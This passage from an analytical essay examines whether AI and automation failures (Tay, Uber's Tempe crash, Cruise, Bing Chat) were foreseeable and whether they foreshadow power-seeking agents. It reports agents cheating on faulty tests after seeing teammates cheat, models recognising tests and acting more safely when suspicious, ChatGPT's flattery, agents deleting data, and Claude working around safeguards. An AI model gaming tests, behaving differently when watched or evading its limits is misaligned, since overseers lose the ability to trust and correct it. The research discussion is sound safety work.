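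Even at face value, Fischhoff's numbers don't account for every complaint about a developer. Telling students that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. A failure that a team would have given a 5 percent chance beforehand would therefore seem in hindsight to have had a chance of nearly 10 percent, still far from obvious. But Fischhoff gave the students a list of four outcomes, while developers have to think of the possible outcomes themselves. Hindsight probably makes that much easier, so the bias could be larger in real cases.

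The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the event, such as a dated warning or an earlier accident, because it exists independently of hindsight. People looking back can still exaggerate how much that evidence stood out at the time. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the American surprise at Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

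### Whether Microsoft should have expected surprises from Tay

*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues that developers should always expect learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions, to do something they did not anticipate. Nobody can be confident how such software will behave after release, so the paper holds that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Microsoft may not have foreseen the particular attack on Tay, but on this view it should have foreseen that there would be some such surprise.

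One objection is that a list of everything conceivable doesn't show which tests to run first. A team with 2,000 ideas for one-hour tests and 200 hours to run them can try only a tenth, and being told to expect surprises doesn't help it choose which.

This objection to the claim about foresight seems right. It is weaker against Miller and colleagues' recommendations, which are mostly meant to limit the damage from surprises and do not require anyone to predict the attack. They want developers to control what the software learns from at first, recruit volunteers instead of experimenting on the public, and submit to something like the review boards that oversee university research on people. They also say that close human monitoring on the first day would have kept the public from seeing any of Tay's abuse.

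The argument also fits Tay less well than they suppose, because Tay's best-documented failure was repeating what users told it to repeat, which needed no learning. They also contrast learning software with ordinary programs, whose developers understand the code well enough to explain an error, but modern language models fall between the two. A model can stay fixed after release, as GPT-4o did between updates, and still surprise the people who trained it.

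A more specific case against Microsoft rests on a precedent from February 2015, when Coca-Cola ran an automated Twitter campaign that turned tweets marked with a hashtag into cheerful pictures. The website Gawker noticed that the campaign had converted a white nationalist slogan. A Gawker editor then built a bot that fed it *Mein Kampf* line by line, and the campaign converted those tweets too (The New Daily, 2015). Coca-Cola scrapped the campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post.

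This was much the same weakness as the one in Tay's repeating game, and it appeared on the same platform 13 months earlier. Microsoft would have known from it which of its 2,000 ideas to try first, because the attack was very likely, the embarrassment would be serious and the test took minutes.

Hobbyists who made Twitter bots also knew that filters miss things. Boing Boing (2016) quoted an interview with the maker of the bot Olivia Taters, who said that it kept producing tweets that got past the filter. Most of the bot makers interviewed deleted offensive tweets by hand. They gave these interviews after Tay's failure, so hindsight may partly explain their surprise at Microsoft, but they had presumably been deleting tweets before then.

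### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator in the driver's seat, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had not released the car as a product, but the crash is a clear example of a hazard that people at the company knew about and the software's design did not account for.

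NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object), and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along her lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

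An earlier NTSB document, quoted by Fortune (2019), said that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more exact final report, the software could recognize a pedestrian anywhere, and it could predict that one would cross away from a crosswalk if it tracked that person continuously under the same label. But it never assigned the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. When the woman's label kept changing, the software had neither a tracking history nor a goal from which to predict her path.

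The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, stopping from about 44 mph takes roughly 140 feet. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before the impact, with some 165 feet to go, would have left enough room to stop.

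The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk as a contributing factor. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also trained its operators to deal with jaywalking pedestrians.

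Nobody could have predicted this particular crossing, but this kind of crossing was easy to identify in advance, and Uber had effectively done so in its operator training. Uber relied on the operator to handle a hazard that the software wasn't designed to anticipate, much as Tesla relied on its drivers. Uber could have tested the software by pulling a dummy with a bicycle across a closed road at night.

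### The earlier cases compared

Four signs help to judge whether a failure was foreseeable. A *public precedent* is an earlier similar failure or published finding about the same weakness. An *internal warning* is a concern that someone inside the company raised or an outsider sent to it before the failure. A *quick test* is one the maker could have run in days with the resources it had. An input belongs on an *ordinary hazard list* if a competent team would have listed that kind of input after thinking about the product, its users and its surroundings.

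The grade in the last column is "known" if there is evidence that the maker was aware of the problem, "listable" if a team could have listed that class of input, and "doubtful" if it is unclear whether a team could have done so. "Not known" means that evidence is missing, not that there was no precedent or warning, since companies seldom publish their internal discussions.

| Case | Public precedent | Internal warning | Cheap test | Ordinary hazard list | Grade |
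|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Coca-Cola's campaign | Not known | Ask it to repeat a slur | Yes | Listable |
| Bing Chat | Long sessions with earlier Microsoft bots | A forum complaint, which may not have reached developers | Chats of 50 messages | Yes | Listable, possibly known |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Not known | Testers' doubts and staff discussions | A sycophancy test | Yes | Known |
| ChatGPT in long conversations | Bing Chat | Not known | Partly, since long chats are harder to judge | Yes | Listable |
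| Tesla, Williston | Industry tests reported in 2011 | Not known | A track test of braking, though not of drivers' attention | Yes | Listable |
| Tesla, Delray Beach | Williston | NTSB recommendations in 2017 | The same as for Williston | Yes | Known |
| Tesla, stopped vehicles | Culver City, for the later crashes | Tesla's own manual | A track test in which the lead car moves aside | Yes | Known |
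| Uber, Tempe | Not known | Operators' experience and training | A dummy with a bicycle | Yes | Known |
| Cruise, the thrown pedestrian | Not known | Not known | A simulation, once someone had the idea | Only in very general terms | Doubtful |
| Cruise, the dragging | Not known | Not known | A dummy under a stopped car | Yes | Listable |
| Waymo, school buses | The Atlanta video, for later violations | The Austin district's letter, for later violations | Partly, since the simulated bus had to prompt the wrong prediction | Yes | Listable, later known |
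| Waymo, the blackout | Smaller outages | Not known | A simulated surge of requests | Yes | Listable |
| Replit's database | Not known | Not known | A project with sample data and a code freeze | Yes | Listable |
| Summer Yue's inbox | Replit, in part | Not known | A large inbox with deletion switched off | Partly | Listable |
| Claude's false police tip | Not known | Not known | Offline copies of real websites | Yes | Listable |

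The columns for easy tests and hazard lists have many favorable entries, but hindsight distorts these two columns the most. Any single test looks easy once you know which one to run, and the table leaves out all the hazards that a team could have listed but that never hurt anyone. The columns for precedents and warnings are more reliable because they rest mostly on records from before the event, but they have the most gaps.

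Delray Beach is the strongest case for foreseeability in the table. The crash there repeated the one in Williston nearly three years later, when Tesla had still not officially answered the two recommendations it had received from the NTSB. The triggering input was also routine. Security staff at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance every day, and the five miles of highway around it had 17 gaps in the median where vehicles could cross.

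Tesla foresaw the hazard and gave the driver the job of handling it. If Tesla offered this as a defense, it would concede that the hazard was foreseeable, and the dispute would be about whether the driver was an adequate safeguard.

The Cruise crash gets two different grades because it involved two failures. The best evidence that the thrown pedestrian was foreseeable is two remarks by Exponent, the consultancy Cruise hired, which Koopman cites. Exponent wrote that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation, and that the car's failure to anticipate her entering its lane contributed to the crash. Exponent made both judgments after the crash. A hazard list would probably have included "a person suddenly enters the lane", but that entry is so general that a team could have tested it many times without testing a case where one car throws someone in front of another.

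Cruise could have foreseen the dragging, since software that moves a car after a collision is an obvious place to look for problems. But no earlier crash or letter is known to have alerted Cruise to the problem, whereas Tesla had left open a gap that investigators had described to it before the Delray Beach crash.

### Hazard analysis under ISO 21448

Developers of driving systems have a standard method for compiling such lists. ISO 21448, the source of Koopman's idea of a functional insufficiency, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups, the known and the unknown.

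Engineers handle known hazardous scenarios by changing the design, restricting where the system runs, or showing through testing that the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown scenarios by driving on roads, running simulations and trying unusual combinations of conditions, and they add any they find to the known group.

The analysis starts from what a function is supposed to do and what it relies on. In Cruise's case, the function was to pull over after a side impact. To do this safely, the software had to correctly determine where the impact was, whether anyone was under the car, and where the edge of the lane was. It could be right or wrong about each, which gives eight combinations, and a team could stage all eight with a dummy and a faulty map. On October 2 the car was wrong about all three, and a team that listed the eight combinations would be unlikely to miss that one.

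The method depends on engineers writing down their assumptions. If nobody at Cruise had noticed that the pullover relied on the map, the list would have had four combinations instead of eight. Whether a shift was foreseeable also depends on whose knowledge counts. Uber's operators knew that people cross away from crosswalks, but the software's design treated such people as if they did not intend to cross.

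The unknown group is also impossible to measure directly. Turing and Good's method roughly estimates how often new kinds of failure will appear, based on the share of failures that are the only one of their kind so far, but it doesn't estimate how much harm they will do.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to analyze because no short description covers what it is supposed to do, but its individual features are easier to analyze. For example, OpenClaw's developers could have written down the assumption that the summary keeps every restriction the user has set, and tested it before anyone gave the agent a real inbox.

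### Forecasting failures from a small test

Some failures belong to a class that the maker has already listed but are too rare to show up in a test. Jones and colleagues developed a method for these failures using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

The line that Jones and colleagues fit to the worst test queries means that, if p is the worst query's probability of failure, −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

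Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails 0.1 percent of the time, and the worst of 1,000 fails 1 percent of the time. If p is the worst query's failure probability, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 should fail almost 5 percent of the time (−ln p = 3.1), and the worst of 100,000 about 13 percent of the time (−ln p = 2.0). A team that ran each of its 1,000 queries once might well have seen no failures.

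One test of this forecasting method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all test sizes, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and accuracy improved with larger tests. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, was too low in 72 percent of cases. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

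The approach also worked on a model's answers to questions about power-seeking and self-preservation under many different standing instructions. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and a model might act differently when it writes freely or uses tools.

The forecasts also depend a good deal on which queries happened to be in the test, because each line is fitted to only ten. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and a popular chatbot would require extrapolating much further. The team also has to define the failure in advance, so the method cannot reveal misbehavior that nobody has thought of.

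The method is also vulnerable to input shifts. Jones and colleagues suggest running it on live traffic after release, which would make it less vulnerable, but by then the public is already exposed to the failures.

### Tests built from real traffic

Testers who replay real inputs can rely less on imagination, because users have already supplied the odd cases. OpenAI's 2026 simulation could have caught calculator hacking before release this way, and *DelusionEval* used replay to find an effect of conversation length that single-message tests would miss.

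Testing on real traffic isn't enough if nobody measures the relevant behavior, as in OpenAI's April 2025 trial of the flattering GPT-4o. The test environment also has to match the live one, and OpenAI's simulation did not always match it.

For driving systems, recordings have the further advantage of showing what happened next. According to the NTSB, Uber already reviewed segments of video from its test cars. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 along the Tempe route, the car encountered someone crossing away from a crosswalk. The 50,000 trips would then have yielded about 50 recordings of such crossings. Uber could have run the software on each one and compared the path it predicted with the path the person took. This would have revealed the errors even if nobody on the team had thought of jaywalking.

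Before a first release, developers have no user traffic to replay, and traffic from a similar product can mislead them, as XiaoIce's probably misled Microsoft about Tay. Old traffic also lacks inputs that the release itself creates, such as the news stories about Bing Chat. Waymo could have replayed every dark traffic signal its cars had met and still not foreseen the effects of the blackout, unless it replayed hundreds of them at once with a realistic number of people answering the cars' requests.

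## Whether such failures foreshadow misbehavior by more capable agents

A robotaxi's hazard list covers mistakes the car might make. Some AI safety researchers worry more about future agents that do harm competently, by gaining money, computing power or control that nobody meant them to have. They see failures like Bing Chat's as small, early examples of the same problem, because in both cases a system behaves well in tests and badly on an input the tests lacked. Others think the resemblance is superficial.

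### Safe on the inputs that arrive, or on all inputs

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls behavior *misaligned* if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but picks the wrong stock lacks competence, but it isn't misaligned. A system engages in misaligned *power-seeking* when it actively tries to gain or keep power because of such a problem, for example by hacking, making backup copies of itself or resisting shutdown.

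Misaligned behavior can be harmful without being power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs the electrical grid for two towns and sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. The failure is triggered by a rare input and may cause suffering, but the system isn't trying to gain control.

Carlsmith calls a system "fully PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and "practically PS-aligned" if it does not do so on any input it will receive. Passing a test suggests only that the system does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on the inputs tested.

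Practical alignment is enough to prevent harm, but developers who rely on it have to know or control what D contains. Carlsmith divides their job into making the system safe on some set of inputs X and keeping all other inputs away from it. X is much like an operational design domain, and it is just as hard to enforce for a system that reads open text. A system could be fully aligned without being perfect, for example by shutting down or asking a person whenever it receives an unintended input.

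Carlsmith also argues that a system with slightly wrong objectives will tend to seek power if it can plan and understands its situation, because power helps with almost any objective. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim and lists it among the places where the argument is most likely to mislead, partly because training might teach agents not to consider plans to gain power. None of the consumer failures tests this claim directly.

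### Wrong goals and Hubinger's reading of Bing Chat

Unfamiliar inputs can reveal a wrong goal as well as a missing skill. In an example that Carlsmith takes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system might learn to look for the arrow instead of the exit. It would still score perfectly on a million test mazes of the same kind, because the arrow and the exit are always in the same place. In a maze with the arrow somewhere else, the system would skillfully navigate to the arrow instead of the exit.

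Hubinger applied similar thinking to a real product in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, posted eight days after the chatbot's launch. He was mainly surprised by how poor its fine-tuning seemed to be. He also offered a "scary hypothesis" that Bing Chat might run on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures of this kind might be harder to remove from larger models. If so, the problem would get worse as models improved.

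A commenter under the same post suggested instead that Microsoft had rushed out a version of GPT-4 without the usual training from human feedback. Later events fit this explanation better. OpenAI brought GPT-4 to ChatGPT a month later without a comparable outbreak of threats, and the much newer GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o in *DelusionEval*. Hostility toward users has not proved harder to remove from larger models, though other faults still might.

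Even people who expect serious danger from AI were cautious about the case of Bing's chatbot. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky answered "yes and no" to whether its behavior showed the first signs of the risks he had written about. His best guess was that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* calls the chance of an AI catastrophe within a century small but real. However, it concludes that Bing was not an example of the most worrying kind of misaligned AI and mostly showed how careful large companies are likely to be.

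### Situations that agents create for themselves

The simplest argument that these failures foreshadow misbehavior by more capable agents is that every test covers only a sample of inputs, and new ones keep appearing after release. This is true of bridges and medicines too, so it can't by itself show that AI agents are especially dangerous. The argument becomes more serious if a single failure could be irreversible. The rule of three, which estimates a maximum failure rate from tests with no failures, can bound that rate at one in a million. That isn't enough for a system that will run a billion times and must never fail, because the bound still allows about a thousand failures.

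Agents make this problem worse because their own actions lead them into new situations. An agent that obtains a password, for example, may then be in a situation its testers never tried. More capable agents can reach more such situations. Developers can block some of them by limiting tools and permissions, as Replit did with its databases. However, Carlsmith points out that planning agents are most useful in complex, unfamiliar environments with little room for trial and error, so customers will pay for agents that work where they have been tested least.

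### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A language model, unlike a car on a test track, can sometimes tell that it is being tested, as OpenAI found with its own transcripts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this ability among the preconditions of the power-seeking argument, which requires that some systems know whether they are in training or in use.

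In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models a benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

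Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. For each model, they used the questions that worked best, up to five, because a question that works well for one model can leave another scoring near chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

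These scores measure what models can do when asked, which is different from what they do unprompted. The real conversations also came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues found that 11 percent of the variation in one set of ratings depended on which model had written the conversation, so some of the apparent skill may come from recognizing a writing style. Still, the trend within each family matches the continuity argument's prediction.

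Evidence that recognizing a test changes behavior is more mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and checked their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent otherwise. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But suspicion did not consistently determine whether a model acted safely. In one episode, the model wrote that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway.

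If suspicion caused the difference for DeepSeek's model, its effect on a test result would depend on how often the model became suspicious. If the model recognized a fifth of its tests, its measured unsafe rate would be 36 percent instead of 39, and if it recognized all of them, the measured rate would be 24 percent, more than a third too low. But suspicion might not be the cause, since a crudely staged hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

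Researchers have also added or removed models' thoughts about being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often models took covert actions in one study, but had at most small effects on open models' answers in another. Some developers now monitor models for test awareness. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that a model mentioned being tested at similar rates in safety tests and live traffic, except on jailbreak tests, but cautions that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

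A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. The Claude models that broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests had instructions describing a simulation. This mistake makes a model dangerous if it is less careful to avoid harm in simulations.

### A chance that developers cannot rehearse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can test an AI system only while it is too weak to take over, since no test can safely include a real opportunity to seize power as an input. The methods that worked in testing would then have to keep working, on the first attempt, once the system is strong enough to take over.

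Developers can stage a fake opportunity to misbehave, much as Cruise could have put a dummy under a car. How much they learn depends on whether the agent believes the opportunity is real. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an agent has dangerous aims, and that such an agent would take any opportunity it thought was real. If it recognizes 90 percent of staged opportunities as fake, independently each time, 20 tests without misbehavior lower the chance that the agent is dangerous from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent. If it recognizes 99 percent, they lower it only to about 8 percent. If the same detail reveals every test as fake, running more of them adds almost nothing.

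Developers can also test for the smaller steps that a takeover would require, such as evading monitoring or stealing a password. These steps occur in ordinary work, and an agent might show a tendency toward them long before it could do much damage. This weakens the claim that nothing relevant can be tested in advance but does not refute it, because an agent that had dangerous aims and understood its situation well would have reason to avoid steps that might reveal them. The fact that a takeover cannot be rehearsed is not evidence that agents will have such aims.

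### Lack of skill and wrong aims

Those who doubt that these failures foreshadow misbehavior by more capable agents can point out that most of the public cases involved no aims. Autopilot did not detect a trailer, Cruise's software misjudged where a woman was, and Tay repeated what people typed. Better perception or filters would have helped in each case. By Carlsmith's definition these are problems of competence, so they are poor evidence that a highly competent system would misbehave.

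ChatGPT's flattery is harder to dismiss. OpenAI wanted helpful replies and partly rewarded replies that users liked, which are usually helpful too. Carlsmith calls such a stand-in a proxy, and describes a system trained on human feedback to grasp objects that instead learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to grasp them. The April 2025 version of ChatGPT similarly became good at flattery, which OpenAI hadn't meant to ask for. Claude's workarounds on real websites also took skill, so a lack of competence doesn't describe them well.

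Neither case involved an agent seeking power for later use. ChatGPT gained nothing from its flattery, and Claude used its workarounds for tasks that people had assigned. Carlsmith acknowledges having no rigorous way to distinguish faulty objectives from other causes, and the distinction is especially unclear for today's language models. Consumer failures therefore provide some evidence that training can produce skilled, unwanted behavior, but very little evidence that this behavior tends toward gaining control.

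### Ability, gradual release and ordinary engineering

More capable models may also cope better with unfamiliar inputs. GPT-5 flattered users much less than GPT-4o, which is good evidence of this in conversation, though OpenAI had trained it specifically to flatter less. But people give better systems more to do. If an agent's failure rate falls tenfold while the number of actions it takes rises a hundredfold, it will still fail ten times as often. Ability also doesn't guarantee good aims. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand what people want from them, and thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it.

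In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against the idea that these failures foreshadow misbehavior by more capable agents. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, and argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Their argument is a more careful version of Microsoft's defense of Tay, that developers have to learn from public use. It fits several of the cases well. Tay embarrassed Microsoft and Bing Chat upset some journalists, but neither could do much besides talk. Microsoft withdrew Tay and fixed much of the trouble with Bing Chat.

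Gradual release works only if behavior in minor tasks predicts behavior in major ones. Summer Yue tried her agent on unimportant mail for weeks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, but the trial didn't reveal a failure that depended on the size of the inbox. Early exposure also doesn't guarantee an early fix. Tesla's problem with crossing trucks became public after one death and caused another nearly three years later. Gradual release would be even less reliable for an agent that could tell minor tasks from major ones, because it could behave differently in each.

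Narayanan and Kapoor also favor ordinary safety engineering, such as limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes, which works whatever the cause of a failure. It is less reassuring when the agent looks for ways around its limits, as Claude sometimes did, because ordinary engineering doesn't plan for a system that tries to disable its own safeguards. Computer security specialists do plan for intelligent opponents, but their defenses fail fairly often. Carlsmith also expects slow human checks to come under pressure as agents get faster.

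### Agents that saw a teammate cheat

Two studies from November 2026 bear on these arguments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

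Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check had labeled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would have recorded a fairly low rate of cheating and missed how often agents in teams cheated after seeing an accepted cheat.

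Rejecting cheats helped only partly. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. This carryover mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

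This is good evidence that agents' own output can create inputs on which they behave much worse, even though Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. If each agent in a team of 16 independently cheats 7 percent of the time, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one will cheat without any planting.

Other details make the result less general than the 94 percent suggests:

- That figure comes from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, which 14 of the 17 experiments used. With one accepted cheat in view, gpt-5.6-terra cheated 58 percent of the time.
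- Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than one of OpenAI's, so the ranking of companies may not be stable.
- Agents did not need a teammate's example. When Vaid merely told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.
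- Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass. Real work offers honest routes to success more often.

In their written reasoning, the agents often cited the acceptance as permission, and a note admitting that the test was faulty cut cheating by gpt-4.1 from 86 to 44 percent. The agents therefore seem more likely to have been deferring to what their team appeared to allow than pursuing a hidden goal. This is still a problem of conduct rather than ability, since they had the skill to solve the task honestly and a rule required them to. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat, which suggests that training can address the problem, at least in this setting.

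### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of the claim that more capable models cope with variety. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly in each of four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

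The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single try, but passed only 85.8 percent of question families on average. The weakest model passed 18.6 percent, so better models are usually more consistent. But general ability is an imperfect guide to consistency. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available, passed 73.7 percent.

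The drop from about 97 to 86 percent is smaller than chance would produce. A model that erred at random on 3 percent of answers would pass only 0.97^16, or 61 percent, of families. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, where the leading models get roughly one answer in five wrong. This is encouraging for testers, because repeating a question and its variants would usually reveal such a weak spot, though asking each question once could easily miss it.

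Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates compound when an agent takes many steps. At 97 percent per step, an agent has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error. This estimate is too pessimistic for most work, because agents can notice and correct mistakes, and because Kelly and colleagues kept only question families whose first question at least one of five earlier models got wrong. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below the leading models.

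About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images. The exam consists of single questions, answered without tools, and gives models no reason to deceive anyone. Its results support the view that progress reduces failures on unfamiliar inputs without eliminating them, but they provide no evidence about the models' aims.

### What carries over to more capable agents

The inputs agents meet in deployment will almost certainly still differ from those used in testing, and the gap will widen as agents work in teams and take long series of actions. A long record of good behavior in easy conditions will remain weak evidence of how an agent will behave in hard ones. Human supervision will probably remain unreliable too. Tesla drivers stopped watching a system that rarely required them to intervene, and people who approve an agent's actions all day may also stop paying attention.

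Misbehavior by more capable agents may be harder to notice. Tay posted its abuse in public and Austin's school buses filmed Waymo's cars, so outsiders noticed within hours or weeks. Claude's false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, even though nothing suggests that the model tried to hide it. An agent that did try could remain undetected much longer. The usual cycle of failure, complaint and repair requires that someone notice the failure and that the maker survive it and still be able to make repairs, as every maker in these cases was.

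None of the consumer cases is a clear example of deliberate power-seeking. The closest examples are Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but people had told those models to attack. The consumer cases are therefore weak evidence that agents will try to take control, though they do give good reason to doubt that clean test results can establish full PS-alignment.

Developers could look for the missing evidence more directly by giving an agent a task it can finish with its existing access, leaving an administrator's password where the agent can find it, and varying how much the setting resembles a test. An agent that takes the password only when it can't otherwise finish the task has much the same fault as Claude on the real websites. An agent that takes it unnecessarily, and more often in settings that look real, would be much stronger evidence for the kind of danger Carlsmith describes.
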